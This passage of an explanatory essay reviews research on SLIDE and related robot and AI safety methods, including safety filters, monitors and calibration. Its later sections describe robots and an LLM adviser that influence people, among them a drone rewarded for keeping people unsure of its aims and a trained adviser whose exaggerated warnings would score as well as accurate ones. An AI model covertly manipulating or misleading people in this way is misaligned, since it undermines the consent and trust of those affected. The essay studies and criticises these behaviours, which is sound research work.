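The humans and robot arms in these experiments were all simulated. A real person may not notice the robot's hand, hesitate halfway, or want one particular mug. The forecaster's task was also easy, because the program that generated its training data also controlled the human in the main test. With real people, it would have to learn from data about some people and predict what others do.

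Pandya's publication page at Carnegie Mellon University, which runs to 2026, lists no further SLIDE experiment, so this gap remains. The follow-up with Liu and Bajcsy, *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025), instead used similar control theory to steer language-model agents away from collisions in simulated driving and from bankruptcy in simulated e-commerce.

A learned safety controller can be tested on people. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) tested 83 people in a car-racing simulator with a safety filter that adjusted their steering and pedals. The filter improved safety and driver satisfaction compared with driving unassisted. It corrects the person at the wheel, so it doesn't have to predict how another person will react to a robot, and the result isn't direct evidence about SLIDE.

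Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) make the most specific published criticism in *I've Changed My Mind*, a paper on robots that help people cook. They object that SLIDE and a related method assume people are "uncertain and receptive to influence", which fails when someone knows what they want. The test with the stubborn human partly answers this, since SLIDE tried to influence it, failed and went elsewhere without colliding more often. They also argue that such methods ignore what the person did before changing goals, which is harder to answer because SLIDE's forecaster sees only the last second of movement. That is probably enough for reaching across a table, but it would not be enough in a kitchen, where chopped vegetables could be for a salad or a stew and the robot has to remember earlier steps to tell which.

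Ghose and colleagues did not run SLIDE in their experiments. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) did not run it either in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, where the robot steers people into situations that reveal their goals. The evidence for SLIDE's advantage therefore still comes from its developers' comparison.

### Attempts to fix the weak points

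Pandya and colleagues suggest calibrating the forecaster, verifying the learned value function, and switching to the worst-case controller when forecasts are poor. Other researchers have since made progress on each, though not with SLIDE.

The usual tool for calibration is *conformal prediction*. Engineers measure the forecasts' errors in a set of fresh encounters, then widen the forecasts until they would have covered, say, 95% of those encounters. The widened forecasts should then cover about the same share of new encounters, provided these resemble the recorded ones. SLIDE assumes that the person stays within the control bound, and conformal prediction could replace that assumption with a measured probability that they do.

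Influence undermines that proviso. Widening the bound makes the robot more cautious, and people react differently to a more cautious robot, so the recorded encounters no longer represent what the robot will meet. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, call this a chicken-and-egg problem. They change the robot's policy in steps and make the calibration robust to the shift in behaviour that each step causes. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, also recalibrate repeatedly, and they derive conditions under which the process settles. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that some of these methods guarantee only that the process eventually settles, which is weaker than guaranteeing safety along the way.

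In *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2026) calibrate the safety margin instead of the forecast and adjust it to the situation. This reduced collisions in their navigation experiments.

Verification has come furthest for the Deception Game, SLIDE's closest relative. Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, simulated 20,000 road crossings with a learned safety filter and counted $k$ failures. The filter's true failure rate is then at most $\epsilon$, with confidence $1-\beta$, if

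$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{N}{i}\, \epsilon^i (1-\epsilon)^{N-i} \le \beta$$

where $N$ is the number of trials and $\epsilon$ is unrelated to the threshold in the control bound. The left side is the chance of seeing $k$ failures or fewer if the true rate were $\epsilon$. With 438 failures and $\beta$ at one in 100,000, Hu could certify the car as safe in 97.34% of crossings. The same formula applied to SLIDE's 19 collisions in 1,000 trials gives a collision rate of at most about 2.8%, at 95% confidence and only for the simulated human in that test.

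Hu's results also show that safety depended heavily on whether the inference hypothesis held. It failed in 475 of the crossings, and 338 of those (71%) ended in a safety failure. When it held, the rate was about 0.5%. Hu therefore trained a classifier to recognise starting situations in which the car was likely to misjudge the person. Excluding those situations, which made up under 5% of cases, raised the certified figure to 99.21%.

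This guarantee applies to one fixed simulated opponent, and the proof assumes that the robot's actions don't change how encounters tend to unfold. Hu acknowledges that this assumption may fail when the robot substantially influences the other person. Because SLIDE is designed to have that influence, the assumption would be the first thing to fix.

For the situations left out, Hu recommends handing control to a more conservative filter, much as Pandya and colleagues propose for SLIDE. But by the time the forecasts have visibly failed, the robot may be somewhere the worst-case controller can't guarantee a way out of. Switching before every risky move would avoid this but give up most of the speed. The conservative controller also has to be good. In Hu's road crossing, a learned filter that ignored the car's belief about the person kept the car safe in only 77.7% of 1,000 trials against an adversary.

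## Bajcsy's wider view of safety, and objections to influence

In her talk *Practical Safety Assurances for Dynamic Human-Robot Interactions* (2022), Bajcsy proposed that robots use data from an ongoing interaction to shift their safety monitors between zero-sum and general-sum models of people, much as Tian and colleagues' merging filter did. A zero-sum model assumes the worst case, in which the person gains whatever the robot loses. In a general-sum model, the person and the robot have their own goals, some of which can overlap. For example, a driver may let the robot merge because neither wants a crash.

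Two years later, in another talk, *Towards Human–AI Safety* (2024), she extended this thinking to AI systems in general, including chatbots. She argued that the safety consequences of a model's output depend on how people respond over time, so nobody can determine them from the output alone.

### Values and needs

Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, divide what people want from an AI system into values and needs. Values are what the system should optimise, such as how much users like its answers. Needs are constraints that it must never violate, however much it would gain. They define a system as safe if it meets a person's critical needs at all times.

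Bajcsy and Fisac's main example is a child who asks a chatbot for help preparing food. The chatbot tells the child to take a bowl, the child picks a metal one, and a few steps later the bowl is in the microwave. A classifier that looks for harmful text would find none in this advice. A safety filter would have to predict what the child might do next and specify a microwave-safe bowl early enough to help. They compare this to a car that has to brake well before it reaches a traffic jam.

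An adjustable bound on human behaviour, like SLIDE's control bound, determines how many responses the system has to plan for. A designer can narrow it to exclude reckless behaviour, such as doing something harmful while knowing the consequences. The bound could then exclude an adult who puts metal in a microwave knowing that it sparks, but it would have to include a child who doesn't know this. This is in tension with Bajcsy and Fisac's demand that AI systems stay safe for "any conceivable human behavior", since the designer decides what counts as conceivable.

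Bajcsy and Fisac's failure set is much broader than SLIDE's. It can include states in which a person is injured, financially ruined, socially ostracised or psychologically harmed. Designers could write some safety needs down as rules, and a model might already have learned others as common sense. GPT-4, for instance, correctly identified a metal bowl in a microwave as a hazard, though Bajcsy and Fisac treat this as anecdotal evidence. Users could also state needs, such as a severe allergy, or the system could infer them over time, for example by detecting that a topic distresses someone.

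Bajcsy takes a similarly broad view of robot safety in her recent talks. In *What Does Safety Mean for Generalist Robots?* (2026), she objected to equating safety with avoiding collisions. A robot arm should also recognise when it is unsure about a request, handle objects gently enough not to break or spill them, and know that overheated things can burn or melt. An undated talk, *Towards Open World Robot Safety*, adds that a robot should never enter an area behind caution tape. Her group is combining large vision-language models and learned models of the world with control theory to give robots this understanding. Neither abstract mentions influence on people, so she currently seems to be focusing on getting robots to recognise more kinds of hazard.

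### What the safety-filter theorem assumes

Bajcsy and Fisac describe the interaction as a game between the AI and a simulated human adversary. Its value function is

$$V(z_0) = \max_{\pi_{AI}}\ \min_{\pi_H}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ \ell(z_t)$$

Here $z_t$ is the AI's internal state at time $t$, its representation of the situation, and $\pi_{AI}$ and $\pi_H$ are the strategies of the AI and the adversary. The function $\ell$ measures the distance to failure and is negative inside the failure set. $V$ is the closest the system comes to failure when both sides play as well as they can.

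The signs are the reverse of SLIDE's. SLIDE's robot can win if $V$ is zero or below, whereas here a state is safe if $V$ is zero or above, so a value of −0.2 means that the adversary can force a failure. The letter $\ell$ also changes meaning, from distance to the target in SLIDE to distance from failure here. This game has no target because an ordinary policy does the task and the filter only prevents failures.

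Like Hsu and colleagues' filter for the race car, this one has a fallback policy and a monitor, which predicts whether the fallback could still keep the system safe after a proposed action. Bajcsy and Fisac prove that such a filter keeps the system out of its failure set forever, whatever the ordinary policy proposes. The theorem assumes that the fallback can keep the system safe from the starting state, that the monitor correctly predicts from then on whether the fallback would succeed, and that people stay within the bound at every step. This last assumption is the counterpart of SLIDE's inference hypothesis.

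Another limitation is that the theorem only keeps the AI out of internal states that it would itself classify as failures. Bajcsy and Fisac give the example of a chatbot that makes a racist remark and doesn't detect the effect on the user. The theorem can hold even though the user is harmed. They also expect that learned systems will offer only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, which leave room for rare disasters. One way to look for such failures is to use an adversary. Bajcsy and Aditi Raghunathan have funding to evaluate AI systems through adversarial multi-player games, according to Schmidt Sciences' grant page *Andrea Bajcsy*.

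### Advice to a simulated driver

In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya and colleagues, including Bajcsy and Fisac, tried a filter of this kind on a language model that advises a driver. The driver is another language model, steering a simulated car past obstacles to a goal. The adviser can't steer, so it can prevent a crash only by getting the driver to change course. A learned monitor scores each action the driver intends to take, and the adviser writes a sentence of advice when the score is too low.

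One simulated driver had no special instructions. The other followed advice only if it seemed particularly urgent.

| Simulated driver | Success alone | Success with advice | Failure alone | Failure with advice | Steps with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 44.9% | 64.2% | 54.7% | 25.4% | 62.1% |
| Heeds only urgent advice | 26.4% | 41.6% | 67.8% | 57.1% | 72.4% |

The advice helped both drivers, although the adviser had to give it on most steps. With the first driver, failures fell by more than successes rose, because about a tenth of the advised runs ended with the driver neither failing nor arriving.

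Pandya and colleagues also gave the adviser a large advantage by putting the correct steering action in its prompt, so it only had to find words that would get the driver to take it. In a separate test with advice at every step, the safety training mattered mainly when the driver needed persuading. The trained adviser got the first driver to the goal in 84.9% of runs, compared with 82.4% for the same language model without the training, which presumably had the same answer in its prompt. For the driver who heeded only urgent advice, the figures were 53.3% and 42.9%.

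In one run with that driver, the adviser stressed the danger of an obstacle and put the recommended action in capitals. The danger was real, and the driver could see that it was receiving advice. But the training rewarded only what happened on the road, so an exaggerated warning that worked would have scored as well as an accurate one.

### How people adapt to an influential robot

Pandya's thesis places this experiment within a larger argument that robots will change people's behaviour, and could change it for the worse, as recommender systems on social media have done. Pandya therefore argues that designers should model this influence explicitly and direct it towards safer and more efficient interactions. The thesis focuses on single interactions and leaves repeated ones to future work.

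Pandya and Bajcsy worked with Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues on *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025), which covers repeated interactions. The paper defines influence narrowly. A robot's behaviour counts as influence only if it makes the person act differently and earns the robot more reward than its original behaviour, regardless of whether the person gains or loses.

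The researchers first tested an existing type of robot car, which assumes that drivers always respond to it in the same way. It tried to slow the human driver down. Each participant encountered it 36 times, on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. Forty-five people took part online, choosing whether to yield or pass, and another 10 drove a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals.

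By the end, the online participants passed the car more often than at the start, except at the roundabout, where few had ever yielded. The people in the simulator also got further along the road in their final encounters. They had practised without the robot car until they reached expert-level scores, so better driving probably doesn't explain the change. They seem to have learned what the car would do and how to avoid it.

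Sagheb and colleagues therefore model people as changing on two timescales:

$$z^{t+1} = g_s(s^t, a_R^t, a_H^t, z^t, \phi^t), \qquad \phi^{t+1} = g_l(s^t, a_R^t, a_H^t, \phi^t)$$

Here $s$ is the physical state, and $a_R$ and $a_H$ are the actions of the robot and the human. The person's current strategy is $z$, for example driving defensively, and $\phi$ is the rules by which they change strategy. A driver may brake at first whenever the robot car cuts in, but after several such merges they may start to accelerate and block it, which is a change in $\phi$. Earlier methods keep $\phi$ fixed. In the new method, the robot estimates both $z$ and $\phi$ from what the person does, and it chooses actions partly for their effect on later encounters.

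In a driving simulator, 20 people met a car with this planner 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection. They also met the older car and a version of it with random noise in its actions. The new car held drivers back more than the other two did, and it was still crossing the intersection first at the end. It had the fewest collisions at the intersection, and on the highway it had about as many as the noisy car. Participants found it harder to predict than the others and felt they had to change their own driving more.

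A study with a real drone used a simpler planner. Eleven people repeatedly crossed the drone's path, 25 times with the new controller and 25 times with an older one. The new controller maximised

$$\lambda H(\phi^{t+1}) + \sum r_R$$

where $r_R$ is the drone's ordinary reward for crossing quickly without a collision. In this study, $\phi$ is the person's estimate of what the drone is trying to do, $H$ measures how uncertain that estimate is, and $\lambda$ sets how much the uncertainty is worth. The drone therefore earned reward for keeping people unsure of its aims. In practice, it switched at random between giving way early and giving way only when someone was close.

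The new drone spent significantly less time backing up, which Sagheb and colleagues interpret as people yielding more. The controller may explain some of the difference, because a drone that sometimes waits longer before giving way may back up less even if people behave the same.

These results are a problem for SLIDE, which Sagheb and colleagues list among the methods that assume people always react the same way. SLIDE updates its belief during a reach, but its forecaster stays the same from day to day. Someone who has lost the blue bottle to the robot every morning for a week might start to grab it first. If the forecaster's training data includes no examples of that, the movement may fall outside the control bound.

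The new framework does not solve this, because it has no equivalent of SLIDE's safe way out. A collision only lowers the robot's reward. In Bajcsy and Fisac's terms, the robot treats avoiding collisions as a value instead of a need. The studies also involved one robot and one person at a time, and Sagheb and colleagues say it is not yet clear how the method would scale to several people.

### Safe, but unfair or manipulative

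A robot could avoid hitting anyone and still achieve its goal at other people's expense. SLIDE's failure set contains only collisions, so the method succeeds if a person at the table gives up the bottle they wanted, whether or not they agreed to give way or understood what the robot was doing.

The conflict is sharper in the driving studies. The car earned more reward the slower the human drove, while participants scored points for making progress. The car's calculations used a collision penalty of 10 points for itself and 100 for the driver, so it could predict that the driver would back down first. Sagheb and colleagues suggest, as an example, that such a car might be used to keep drivers to a safe speed, but the reward contained no speed limit, so the car gained even from slowing drivers who were already at a safe speed.

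Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, had already objected to cars that optimise a purely selfish cost function. They observed that cars go from too cautious to too aggressive as engineers get better at this optimisation. They proposed adding a courtesy term that measures how much the car's behaviour increases another driver's cost. Cars with this term left more space when they merged in front of someone.

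Making SLIDE courteous would be harder, because a reach-avoid game only separates winning from losing. A designer could, for example, treat delaying someone by more than three seconds as a failure, but a delay of 2.9 seconds would then count the same as no delay.

Whether influence amounts to manipulation is a separate question. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) found no agreed definition of manipulation, but they identify four factors that definitions tend to draw on. One is incentive, meaning that changing people's behaviour increases the system's reward in training. Another is intent, in the limited sense that the system plans around the effect. The others are harm and covertness, which is how far people are unaware of what the system is trying to change.

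By these criteria, SLIDE has an incentive to make people move out of its way, and arguably intent, since it learns which movements achieve that. But people can see the arm reaching, and the harm is usually no worse than having to take a mug. The drone is more serious because its reward for uncertainty gives it an incentive to be covert. Carroll and colleagues point out that people cannot consent to influence they are unaware of. They also warn that planning over longer periods gives a system more opportunities to manipulate, and long-term planning is the purpose of the 2025 framework.

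*Responsible Personalisation* (2026), on robots that adapt to individual users, puts more weight on whose interests the influence serves. On that view, evaluators have to compare the influence's effect with the person's own goals, as well as detecting the influence. The risk is greatest in long-term interactions, where influence can accumulate. The driver-advice experiment does well on this test because the driver also wants to avoid the obstacle, while the car that slows people down does badly.

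Telling people about the influence may not be enough either. Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Isn't Power*, argue that social robots trigger instinctive responses that people may be unable to resist even when they know how the robot works. Most of their examples involve robots that smile, chat or share secrets, which are very different from an arm reaching for a bottle. But they also cite evidence that people attribute intentions to a moving stick, and they include hesitation gestures among the techniques that concern them. So a notice beside the table saying that the robot may try to influence people would be weak evidence of consent.

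The criticism closest to Bajcsy's own work comes from Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*. Four of them also worked on the 2025 framework. They argue that keeping influence through unpredictable behaviour narrows safety margins and makes people trust the robot less. Their alternative minimises a weighted cost,

$$\beta\, C_{\text{infl}} + (1-\beta)\, C_{\text{trust}}$$

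where the first term penalises losing influence, the second penalises erratic behaviour, and the designer chooses $\beta$ between 0 and 1. In a study of repeated lane merges, people trusted this car significantly more than cars that relied on unpredictability, and it did its task about as well. It is a real improvement in openness, but the car still tries to stop drivers from concluding that it will give way, and the designer decides how much their trust is worth.

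### How far the replies go

One reply is that a robot near people inevitably influences them, as Sagheb and colleagues point out. They add that a car that always yields may teach drivers to be aggressive. Mun and colleagues similarly note that drivers refuse to let a hesitant car merge. This is a good argument against demanding that robots have no influence and against assuming that a timid robot is fair, but it doesn't justify every use of influence. A robot that happens to be in someone's way differs in incentives and intent from one that has learned which movements will make them step aside.

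SLIDE's defenders could also say that people remain free to refuse. The robot is supposed to have a safe way out, and in simulation it backed off from a stubborn human and took something else. This makes SLIDE less coercive than a robot that relies on people to yield. Still, someone who moves because they fear a collision has hardly consented, and they may not know that the robot would have backed off. A robot that backs off only when people resist also takes bottles from the more accommodating people.

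Bajcsy and Fisac acknowledge that others could misuse their methods to manipulate people, but are cautiously optimistic. They expect a safety filter's predictions to be harder to exploit because the filter considers every plausible response without needing to know which is most likely. Large sets of possible responses should also cover people whose behaviour is unusual in the training data. They add that the filter must be secure against tampering, which will require standards and regulatory oversight.

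The first two reasons apply less well to SLIDE, which depends on forecasts of how a person will react to its plan. It excludes unlikely responses, so people who move in unusual ways are the most likely to fall outside its bound.

The 2024 paper also answers the objection that safety means only avoiding collisions, because its failure set can include psychological harm. That would rule out frightening or humiliating people, provided the robot could detect the harm. It would not obviously rule out unfairness, because losing a few seconds at a merge every morning does not violate a critical need. Designers could add consent or honesty as a separate constraint, but they would have to define it in terms of something the robot can observe. SLIDE, for example, could not determine from its observations of the arms and the objects whether the person minded giving up the bottle.
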